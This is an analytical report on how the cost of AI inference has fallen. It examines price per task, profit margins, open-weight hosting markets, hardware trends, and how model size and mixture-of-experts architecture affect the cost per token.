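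A single price cut may account for much of the fall in that example. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% (Willison, 2026). If Emberson and Roodman used the new price, the cut contributed a factor of 5, and the fall would have been 145x at the old price. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, work on the low-level programs that run on the chips helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these two software savings multiply, they amount to about 1.4x. The rest of the fivefold cut must have come from other savings or a smaller margin, but the price alone isn't enough to determine which.

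Emberson and Roodman compare their rate of 13x a year with the history of other technologies. The price of DNA sequencing fell by 1.84x a year between 2001 and 2025, and that of computing by 1.51x a year between 1940 and 2001. Newspapers reported that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing. That comparison uses logarithms (ln 13 is about four times ln 1.84), so it means that the price of AI falls about as much in one year as the price of sequencing did in four. They acknowledge that they are comparing fairly uniform products with a changing mixture of services.

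Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for these tests, although, according to Hindustan Times, they don't think this alone can explain the result. A good benchmark score is not the same as useful work. Customers save less than the estimate suggests, because they don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. There are only three years of data, and several reasonable ways to average them. A chart in the report shows costs falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in about five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the part before 2023 was extrapolated from the later trend and from outside research.

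The 13x and Epoch's earlier median of 50x come from studies that use different benchmarks, scores and periods. Emberson and Roodman also include the slower declines that follow once a level of performance is no longer new. The difference between the two figures therefore can't be attributed to longer answers alone.

### The cost of programming tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with short, checkable answers. WeirdML is closer to ordinary work. For each of its 19 unusual machine-learning problems, a model writes code, receives feedback on the code's performance and tries again, with up to five attempts in total. The cost of a task includes the tokens from every attempt.

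GPT-4's June 2023 version cost about $0.60 a task. By the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, could match its score for about $0.0014 a task, a roughly 430-fold drop. The price fell about 16-fold a year if measured to August 2025, or about 60-fold a year if measured to the Llama model's release in December 2024. The rates differ because no cheaper model matched the score between those dates, as also happened on HumanEval.

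Across all the score levels on WeirdML combined, the cost of reaching a given score halves about every two months, or falls 65x a year. That estimate depends on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and puts all the error in the costs, gives 33x a year. Putting all the error in the dates gives 146x, and the 65x figure is a compromise between the two. The score levels share many of the same models, so they don't independently confirm the trend.

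On Aider Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the three ways of fitting the line give price declines of about 31x, 365x and 3,200x a year. The benchmark has 225 exercises in six programming languages, but its cost data cover little more than a year and include few small, cheap models. The programming data are evidence that the cost of completing tasks has fallen rapidly, but they are a weak basis for choosing between 13x and 65x a year.

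The WeirdML costs come from runs in the summer of 2025, even for models released years earlier, so they may differ from the costs at release. This probably matters little for models sold only by their developers, who tend not to change the price of an existing model. But several companies may host an open-weight model, and competition between them may have lowered its price since release. The series would then show the saving earlier than customers received it. This error is limited because open-weight models had a large effect on the results only from 2025.

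### Paying for wrong answers

Expenditure at fixed score tells a customer what it costs to run a model that gets, say, 80% of questions right. It doesn't include the cost of dealing with the other 20%. Erol and colleagues address this in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) by calculating the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

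If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, a customer needs four attempts on average, so each correct answer costs four times as much as an attempt. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with automated tests may be able to check answers easily, but a patient asking for medical advice can't.

This measure can reverse the conclusion in the invented example above, where the old model charged 0.7 cents for an answer and the new one 2.1 cents. Suppose that on a set of difficult problems the old model is right 20% of the time and the new one 90%. A correct answer then costs 3.5 cents from the old model and 2.3 cents from the new one. Since the new model's answers cost three times as much, it is cheaper per correct answer wherever it succeeds more than three times as often. On easy questions, which both models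 usually get right, the new model's extra working is a waste of money.

For each kind of task, Erol and colleagues find the lowest cost-of-pass among the models and compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert. They sort the models into three families: lightweight models (less than $1 per million tokens), large models, and reasoning models. To estimate how much each family contributed, they recalculate the lowest cost without it. They also test common techniques for improving results by running a model more, and find that the improvement is rarely worth the expense.

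Gundlach and colleagues cite rates of decline from this work of 24.5x a year on MATH-500 and 3.23x a year on AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems. The price fell more slowly on the harder test, the reverse of what one would expect if developers were simply making hard reasoning cheaper fastest. Both figures come from a short period in which a few releases could change the result, so they show more about how much the rate varies between tests than about either kind of mathematics.

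### Why Zhu found no clear decline

Zhu's index for the whole market showed the quality-adjusted price per token falling by 1.7x a year. Zhu also calculated three indexes of the price per completed task, multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it needed to complete a fixed set of evaluations. The uncertainty interval for each of these indexes' rates of change includes zero, so the data don't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a task fell.

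This result may be consistent with Emberson and Roodman's 13x, because an interval that includes zero can also include a substantial fall. Zhu's data are too limited to distinguish a substantial fall from no change. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts in a single round in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. About two-thirds of the observations are from before July 2026.

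Zhu's series also include only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's data that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score. The series cover only models with a token count from the summer of 2026, so they leave out older models that Artificial Analysis didn't measure then. Zhu concludes that the series cannot be used to test the decline that Emberson and Roodman report.

Even with perfect data, the two results could differ, because Zhu averages across the market while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest adequate model. If most new models have lower prices per token but generate many more tokens, while a few have low prices and generate few tokens, the average price of a task could stay level while the lowest price falls quickly. Emberson and Roodman have much better data on the lowest price, which matters more for measuring algorithmic progress.

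### What a shorter answer is worth

If compute per token stays the same, a model that completes a task with half as many tokens uses half the compute, or slightly less than half on long texts because attention has less earlier text to process. Using fewer tokens per task is as much algorithmic progress in inference as using a smaller model, but a series of token prices does not measure it.

Using fewer tokens saves less compute if the new model needs more compute for each token. GPT-5.2 used 8.6x fewer tokens than o4-mini on FrontierMath, but OpenAI charged almost 3x as much per token. Inference compute fell by only about 3x if the higher price reflects a larger model, but may have fallen by the full 8.6x if it reflects a higher markup. OpenAI hasn't published the parameter counts needed to tell which explanation is right.

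Shorter answers usually require additional training. Epoch AI notes that developers can train models to reason more concisely, and that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models have also become better at solving problems in a single forward pass, without writing out any working. Doing so could replace long chains of reasoning on some tasks, but it may depend on larger models, which take more compute to train and run.

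The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how training and inference trade off in reasoning models, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1 showing its score on the AIME mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100x more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100x more reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. Training gave roughly half the improvement for the same multiple of compute, so matching the gain from 100x more inference would take two successive 100x increases in training, or 10,000x. By the same reasoning, making up for a tenfold cut in inference would take about 100x more reinforcement learning.

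Epoch AI doubts that this exchange rate is reliable. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the charts have few data points. Reinforcement learning was also a small part of the training budget at the time, so a large multiple of it was less expensive than it sounds. Better methods could also improve the rate. In one comparison at much smaller scales, one training method gained more than twice as much as another from the same multiple of compute. An improvement of that size would make the exchange roughly even. Ord, however, thinks reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, in which case some of the improvement from training would come with a higher inference bill.

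A developer who does more training to shorten a model's answers improves inference efficiency but uses more training compute to reach the same score. The price per task falls, and a forecaster who treats that fall as a saving in training compute will conclude that training compute fell when it rose.

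## Removing profit margins and hardware from the price

The price of a completed task doesn't show how much computation the task took, because it also depends on the provider's markup and on what the provider pays for each operation. Both have changed since 2023, and neither change is algorithmic progress. Markups are harder to remove because most companies keep their margins private, while chip prices are public.

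### A markup can shrink only once

Once rivals match a new capability, competition pushes its price towards cost. The price can't stay below cost for long unless investors cover the losses, but the cost can keep falling as long as engineers find savings.

In this invented example, the cost of a task falls 3x every year. Competition lowers the markup from 4 to 1 during the first year, and it stays at 1.

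| Years since launch | Cost of 1,000 tasks | Markup | Price of 1,000 tasks | Average annual fall in price since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 4 | $40.00 | |
| 1 | $3.33 | 1 | $3.33 | 12x |
| 2 | $1.11 | 1 | $1.11 | 6x |
| 4 | $0.12 | 1 | $0.12 | 4.2x |

An analyst with one year of data would report progress of 12x a year, four times the true rate. The error shrinks as the series gets longer:

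annual fall in price = annual fall in cost × (first markup ÷ last markup)^(1/years)

Most price series for language models cover only one to three years, so a one-time drop in profit margins can greatly change the annual rate of decline. Suppose OpenAI sold GPT-4 at ten times its cost in March 2023, and Google sold Gemini 2.0 Flash at cost in February 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU fell about 17x a year between those dates, but the underlying cost would have fallen only about 5x a year. The tenfold markup is a guess, but even a markup that large would leave a substantial fall in cost to explain.

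In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out that the distinction matters for forecasts because price cuts from competition end when the price reaches its competitive level, while technical improvement could continue for much longer.

Du dates the start of fierce competition to May 2024. A statistical test for a change in the price trend gave its strongest result at the start of that month, just before OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. The test can date the change but can't show that competition caused it, because the two companies' new models may have been cheaper to run as well as more aggressively priced. The test also had only 16 prices from before the change.

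### Why list prices differ from costs

Even with a stable market, a posted price can be a poor guide to the cost of serving a token.

Some hosts temporarily offer models for free to attract customers. Gundlach and colleagues exclude prices of zero for this reason, but they can't identify promotional prices above zero. Large customers can also negotiate private rates that don't appear in public price histories.

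Providers can also charge less when a customer sends the same opening text many times, because they can store its processed form and reuse it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, notes that this caching often brings effective prices below list prices. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, but only $0.14 for input already in its cache. On a day when 56.3% of input came from the cache, the average at those prices would have been $0.32.

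A provider pays for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so if they would otherwise be idle, any price above the cost of the extra electricity is worth accepting. DeepSeek gave discounts at night, when demand was low, and also moved spare machines to research and training. A provider with no spare chips has little reason to lower its price, since it can already sell everything it can produce.

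Prices can also stay still while costs fall. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues used OpenRouter data to show that 1.8% of prices for closed models changed in a typical week, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. Weighted by use, the shares were 0.9% and 10.5%. If OpenAI or Anthropic finds a cheaper way to run an existing model, the saving usually goes into its margin and appears in the price series only if the company passes it on with a later model.

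### DeepSeek's theoretical margin

In 2025, DeepSeek published serving costs, which outsiders rarely see, for 24 hours of its V3 and R1 service. According to The Decoder, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the cost as $87,072, assuming that each Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, the total would rent about 1,800 chips for the day.

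Had DeepSeek charged R1's list prices for every token, its revenue would have been $562,027, with about $48,000 from cached input, $146,000 from other input and $368,000 from output. DeepSeek reported this as a profit of 545% of cost, which means revenue would have been about 6.5 times cost.

Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes the company as saying its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical amount. DeepSeek's website and app were free, V3 cost much less than R1, and customers paid less at night. DeepSeek would have covered its chip rental if it collected about 15.5% of the theoretical amount, but the disclosure doesn't show whether it did. The $87,072 rental figure also excludes training and staff costs.

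Outside engineers got a similar result. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's model on 96 Nvidia H100 chips for $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's own price. Each group of eight chips generated 22,300 tokens a second, or 80 million an hour, so the estimate implies about $2 per chip-hour. The estimate is for a system running at full load, and each token would cost twice as much if the chips were busy only half the time.

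Du calculates that in early 2025 DeepSeek's $0.55 input price for R1 was 96% below the $15 that OpenAI charged for o1, and concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power. The price gap supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1 needs for each token. DeepSeek's figures do show that even a very low price can include a large markup that competition has not yet removed.

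### Anthropic's widening margin

Anthropic published much better evidence on 26 October 2026, when it filed for a stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of two years. The last three rows of the table show revenue divided by different measures of cost.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
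| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue ÷ that cost | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Revenue ÷ that cost plus estimated free use | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Revenue ÷ all compute and infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue from customers barely covered the cost of the computation they used. A year later, the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the share taken by cloud companies that resell Claude. Its total spending on compute and infrastructure, including training and research, fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

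The markup therefore rose about sixfold in a year when many writers assumed competition was reducing margins. If Anthropic had sold the same mix of products at unchanged list prices, its cost per token would have fallen about 6x, and a price series would have shown no progress.

That calculation is only illustrative, because the figures cover the whole company, including monthly subscriptions, and the mix of products changed as revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so some of the improvement may come from making fuller use of machines it had already paid for. It says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its supply of compute, which would help it keep prices high.

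In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. It attributed the savings to lower prices and improved efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. If so, these reductions came from lower costs rather than a smaller markup.

No comparable public account exists for OpenAI, which has postponed its listing until 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna came from a smaller margin.

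Correcting for markups can therefore make the estimated fall in cost smaller or larger than the fall in price. The price of matching GPT-4 probably fell faster than the cost, because the starting price was for a new product with no rivals. Anthropic's prices probably fell more slowly than its costs.

### One open-weight model, many prices

Open-weight models may offer a way around the secrecy. Any company with enough chips can download the parameters and sell access, so no seller should be able to charge far more than cost. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and the most popular open-weight models had more than 20 hosts each.

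Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. Some of this gap may be markup, but the benchmarks may also miss real differences in quality, and customers may distrust open-weight models or want better support. Despite the discount, open-weight models supplied less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter for much of the period.

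This premium could affect the GPT-4 price series, because on three of Epoch's five benchmarks the record starts with a closed model and ends with an open-weight one. If the whole 7x gap were markup, the switch from closed to open-weight would by itself account for a price decline of about 2.7x a year over two years.

Hosts of the same model often charge quite different prices, so either competition doesn't force every host to charge its cost or their costs differ. Demirer and colleagues measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of each model's prices by their average. The ratio was as high as 1.7 for open-weight models. It was usually close to zero for closed models, because the developer's contracts generally fix the price.

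The blended price of DeepSeek's R1 has differed more than fourfold between providers, though for different versions of the model. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) lists the June 2025 prices of the hosting company Fireworks for an updated version as $3 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. DeepSeek itself charged $0.55 and $2.19 for the original version.

Customers may be paying for better service. Hosts of the same model differ widely in speed, and Demirer and colleagues found that faster ones charge more. A host that runs fewer requests at once can answer each one sooner, but it gets less work out of its chips. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models in late 2025, found that list prices varied less than speed, maximum text length and compatibility with other software.

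Weak competition is another possibility. Of the open-weight models that Demirer and colleagues counted in late 2025, 137 had only one host. They also estimated how much customers respond when a host changes its price. The elasticity was just above one, so a 10% price cut brought in only slightly more than 10% extra use. Under the textbook formula, a profit-maximising company sets:

markup = elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

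The most profitable price is 1.25 times marginal cost when the elasticity is 5, and 3 times when it is 1.5. The low estimate therefore suggests that hosts could charge well above cost, but it comes from day-to-day price changes, and customers may need more time to switch. Demirer and colleagues also caution that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

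### A regression on the price of a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to infer algorithmic progress from prices, using open-weight models to control for markups. They calculated the price of running each benchmark from the lowest input and output prices that any host charged for a model. When a price fell, they added the model to the dataset again at the new price. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models.

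They then fitted the following equation:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more it costs to run a model with a higher score, and β₂ measures how prices change over time at the same score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 a year means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 99% counts as a slightly larger improvement than going from 50% to 90%. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because scores can't exceed 100% and because earlier studies found that they follow an S-shaped curve as training compute increases.

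The main results exclude dominated models. A model is dominated if an earlier model was cheaper and scored at least as well, or scored higher and cost no more. A customer who cared only about price and benchmark score would have no reason to choose one. On GPQA Diamond, this filter kept 53 of the 135 prices in the regression, and 35 of the 72 prices for open-weight models.

### From 5.3x to 3.2x

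The price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3x a year among all undominated models and 4.6x a year among undominated open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues treat the slower rate as closer to the rate of technical progress because hosts of open-weight models have less room to cut their margins. They add that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the two groups should improve at about the same pace.

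The next step removes the effect of falling hardware prices. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware of a fixed performance gets 30% cheaper each year, so computation that cost $1 costs $0.70 a year later. This is a fall of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43x. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x.

The table also gives their results for OTIS Mock AIME, the practice mathematics competition. A factor below 1 means that the price rose.

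| Sample | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | OTIS Mock AIME (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated models, all kinds | 5.3x (2.4–11.5) | 11.7x (5.3–25.9) |
| Undominated open-weight models | 4.6x (2.2–9.6) | 4.7x (1.9–11.3) |
| Undominated open-weight models, after hardware | 3.2x (1.5–6.8) | 3.3x (1.4–7.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2x (0.6–2.4) | 2.7x (1.4–5.2) |
| All open-weight models, after hardware | 0.85x (0.4–1.7) | 1.9x (1.0–3.6) |

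The rate for undominated open-weight models is almost the same on both benchmarks, but the estimated effect of competition differs. If the difference between the first two rows comes from shrinking markups, competition lowered prices by about 1.15x a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5x a year on the mathematics test. The true effect could be anywhere in that range or outside it, since the intervals for the two rows overlap on both benchmarks.

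For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software repairs, the overall rate was 4.7x a year, but only 13 prices passed the filter and the interval ran from 0.7x to 32x. Almost all the models Epoch had tested were closed, so Gundlach and colleagues couldn't estimate a rate for open-weight models.

The rate also depends heavily on the score. When Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond results into bands, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest, the same pattern Epoch found in its 9x to 900x range. In the 40% to 60% band, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones. They suspect that competition caused the drop, because a new technique available to everyone should have lowered both prices.

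### The best score gets more expensive

These declines are all for a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the price of running whichever model held the record, which rose 3x to 18x a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. If a given result becomes 10x cheaper to compute but the next improvement takes 100x as much computation, the new record-holder costs 10x as much to run as its predecessor.

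Some of the progress in scores therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the record score improved 48% faster than the price-adjusted trend among undominated models. The gap was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on the mathematics test. Customers who want the best available model may not notice any savings, even as last year's level of performance becomes much cheaper.

### The choice of models changes the answer

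When dominated models are included, most of the measured progress disappears. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, less than the assumed improvement in hardware. After the hardware correction the factor is 0.85x, so the average open-weight model needed about 18% more spending each year to reach the same score. The interval ranges from a larger rise to a fall of 1.7x a year.

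The filter can also create a downward trend by itself, because it keeps expensive early models but drops later models with the same score unless they are cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues have a reasonable defence for leaving out models that offer poor value on GPQA Diamond. Developers build models for many purposes, such as fast replies or good performance in other subjects, so these models may be good value elsewhere. But leaving them out means the estimate of 3.2x describes only the most efficient open-weight models, and some of it may come from the selection rather than from efficiency.

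The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats the 35 prices as independent, although some belong to the same model at different dates, and treats the hardware trend as exactly known. Even as published, the interval is wide. Over three years, costs would fall about 3.4-fold at 1.5x a year and more than 300-fold at 6.8x a year.

The sample also includes price cuts but leaves out price rises, which tends to make the estimated decline faster. These rises generally happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. Excluding them is reasonable if the host lost interest in the model. But if the host withdrew because it was losing money, its earlier price was below cost, and the rise contained useful information about costs.

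### When hosts don't charge their costs

The open-weight control doesn't require hosts to sell at cost, because a constant markup would raise every price by the same factor and leave the rate of decline unchanged. A markup distorts the estimate only if it changes during the study.

Competition may well have lowered the markup on open-weight models, since the number of hosts more than tripled between November 2024 and December 2025, which covers most of the second half of the data. If the lowest markup fell from 2 to 1 over a year and a half, competition would account for about 1.6x a year, and the rate for algorithms would drop from 3.2x to 2.0x. If hosts instead first sold at a loss to win customers and later raised their margins, the true rate would be higher than 3.2x.

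Taking the lowest price helps to exclude hosts that charge extra for speed. Readers of an earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues questioned whether even the lowest open-weight price was close to cost. The team agreed that many hosts probably still priced for fast service, but hoped that always using the lowest price would at least keep the comparison consistent.

The cheapest host may also be selling a slightly different product. Demirer and colleagues note that hosts can limit the length of text a model accepts or store its parameters less precisely. Gundlach and colleagues take their prices from the cheapest host and their scores from Epoch's own tests, so the model sold at the lowest price may not reach the score that the regression pairs with that price.

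### One hardware trend for every chip

The figure of 1.43 comes from an analysis by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI. Its title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30% a year. Taken literally, that is a factor of 1.30, which would make the GPQA Diamond result 3.5x instead of 3.2x. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the regression.

Numerical precision is a more serious problem. A chip can perform more operations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, and newer chips support shorter formats than older ones. A host that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can get more operations for its money, on top of any fall in chip prices. If the hardware trend compares chips at the same precision, dividing by it won't remove this saving.

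The remainder then counts as algorithmic progress. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues explicitly include techniques that don't reduce the number of operations, such as lower precision and better scheduling of requests. That is a legitimate definition of progress in inference, but premise 3 requires an estimate of how much the computation per task has fallen, and the 3.2x isn't one. The distinction also matters for training, because better scheduling of customers' requests doesn't make a model cheaper to create.

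Many hosts rent their chips by the hour, and rents also depend on how scarce chips are. The correction is too small if rents fell faster than the assumed trend, and too large if a shortage kept them high.

Du tries to separate the causes without assuming a hardware trend and gets a very different result. Hardware contributed −0.9% of the reduction in cost, and almost all the rest is a residual that Du attributes to software and architecture. But the residual contains everything the calculation doesn't measure, including falling markups. Du also finds that competition accelerated the decline after May 2024, which is a reason not to attribute the whole residual to technology.

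### An estimate from prices on a single date

The earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues avoids the hardware correction by comparing the prices of old and new models at about the same time, between May and July 2025. Every host then had access to the same generation of chips, so a price difference between two models should come mainly from the models and the software that runs them.

They measured quality with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question. In one method, they divided models into three bands by score and tracked the lowest price in each band by release date. Among open-weight models, the price fell between 7x and 28x a year, with a geometric mean of about 12x. The other method, a regression on all open-weight models that scored between 40% and 70%, showed a fall of 3x to 4x a year.

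Following only record-low prices gives a much faster decline than including every model, which explains the gap between 3x and 12x as well as the gap in the later study. Prices for old models can exaggerate the decline further, because a model that few people still use may have only one or two hosts, with little reason to cut the price.

This analysis also used prices per token, so it did not account for newer models that write longer answers. Input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so the blended price, which is weighted towards input, overstates the savings for work that mostly involves generating text. The 3x to 4x estimate does not independently support the later 3.2x, because the same team obtained both from Artificial Analysis prices and both depend on the open-weight control.

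### A comparison with energy use

Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't use API prices. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues measured the accuracy and power consumption of small models on computers and graphics cards outside data centres. They report a 3.1x improvement from better models, which looks very close to 3x a year.

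But the 3.1x figure covers 2023 to 2025, so the annual rate is lower than 3x. It is about 1.8x if the period is two years, or 2.3x if it is the 16 months given in a chart caption in the same paper.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide the share of queries a model answers successfully by the power it draws. The best small model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the queries and the best of 2025 on 71.3%, a 3.1x increase. They credit the remaining 1.7x gain to hardware, which matches the fall in power from about 290 watts to 170. The 3.1x therefore measures how much more often the models succeed, not how much less energy they need to succeed equally often.

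The hardware part is also hard to use as an annual rate. The hardware gain is 1.7x when measured by power but 5.9x when measured by energy per query, because newer devices also finish sooner. The graphics card that represents 2023 has a datasheet from March 2019, so the comparison covers more than two years of hardware development. The tests also ran one query at a time, whereas API providers process many together, which uses far less energy per query.

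Saad-Falcon and colleagues give good evidence that small models have become much more useful, but their 3.1x gain can't confirm that the price of a fixed score falls 3x a year. The gain also can't continue at that rate for long, because the best model of 2025 already succeeds on 71.3% of the queries, and a model that succeeded on all of them would improve the ratio by only another 1.4x.

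## How model size and architecture lower the cost of a token

Apart from markups and chip prices, the price of a token depends on the model and the software that runs it. Developers can make tokens cheaper by building a model that does less arithmetic per token, or by doing the same arithmetic in fewer chip-hours. Only the first method reduces inference compute, and it doesn't always reduce training compute.

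### What a chip does to generate a token

To generate a token, a chip performs about two operations for every active parameter. It has to read those parameters from its memory, because they don't fit in the small, fast storage next to the arithmetic units. It also reads the key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far. For every earlier token, the cache holds two lists of numbers from each layer of the model, called a key and a value. The layer uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is to the next one, and the value holds the information to pass on. Storing the keys and values means the chip doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

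Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled these costs. For a dense model and a short text, where the cache is small, the chip time per token is the larger of two amounts:

Reading time = (bytes per parameter × parameters) ÷ (requests in the batch × bytes read per second)

Arithmetic time = (2 × parameters) ÷ operations per second

A batch is a group of requests that the chip processes together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch, so the requests share the reading time, but each request still needs its own arithmetic. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two tasks determines how long the batch takes.

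The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. It uses Erdil's assumptions that an Nvidia H100 costs $2 an hour and sustains about 70% of its advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of its advertised memory speed.

| Requests in the batch | Reading, per million tokens | Arithmetic, per million tokens | Cost per million tokens |
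|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31.40 | $0.11 | $31.40 |
| 10 | $3.14 | $0.11 | $3.14 |
| 100 | $0.31 | $0.11 | $0.31 |
| 283 | $0.11 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | $0.11 | $0.11 |

Serving one customer at a time costs nearly 300 times as much per token as serving 283 together. A batch larger than that makes each customer wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

Real services cost more than $0.11, mainly because customers want quick replies. A provider can speed up a reply by splitting the model across several chips, but the chips then spend time exchanging results. In Erdil's full model, which includes these delays, a sensible set-up for Llama 3 70B costs $0.52 per million tokens and gives each user 69 tokens a second.

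Input tokens are cheaper to process than output tokens. The whole input is available at the start, so the chip can process many input tokens each time it reads the parameters, but it has to generate output tokens one after another. Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. The gap was somewhat smaller in DeepSeek's service, where each chip processed 4,026 new input tokens or generated 1,850 output tokens a second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

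With long texts, reading the cache can cost more than reading the parameters. Each customer's text needs its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't spread this cost. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes in the cache for each token of text. After 100,000 tokens, the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache to generate the next one. At $2 per chip-hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

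### Mixture of experts

The cost of a token can be split into two factors:

Cost per token = active parameters × cost per active parameter

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the number of parameters used for each token but increases the number that must be held in memory. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In 58 of its 61 layers, a small router chooses 8 of 256 expert sub-networks for each token, and one further expert processes every token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that the experts in each of these layers contain about 11.3 billion parameters, compared with 0.19 billion for attention. Experts therefore make up about 98% of the model, and most of them are inactive for a given token.

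The provider still has to keep every expert in memory. The model takes up over 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter (*FengHuang*, 2025), or about half that at 8 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so even the 8-bit version needs at least nine chips, while a dense model of 37 billion parameters would fit on one.

Batching also works less well, because different tokens go to different experts and a larger batch makes the chips read more of the model. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts at random, one request uses 3% of the experts in a layer, 32 requests use 64%, and 100 requests use 96%. By then the chips are reading nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters but using only 37 billion for each token. On Erdil's assumptions, reading parameters and doing arithmetic take equal time at a batch size of about 280 for a dense model and about 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

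DeepSeek deals with this by spreading the work over many machines. Its smallest unit for generating output has 320 chips. In each layer, a chip holds one expert and uses it for requests from the whole unit. Even so, each expert usually processes no more than 256 tokens at a time, and DeepSeek reports that memory still limits the speed. A company with few customers wouldn't have enough requests to use such a system fully.

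Erdil's model shows how much of the saving this can use up. It compares the cost of processing short texts for models with 8-bit parameters, assuming customers value fast replies highly. The last column divides the cost by the number of active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Cost per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
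| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 0.4 cents |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 0.3 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 3.0 cents |

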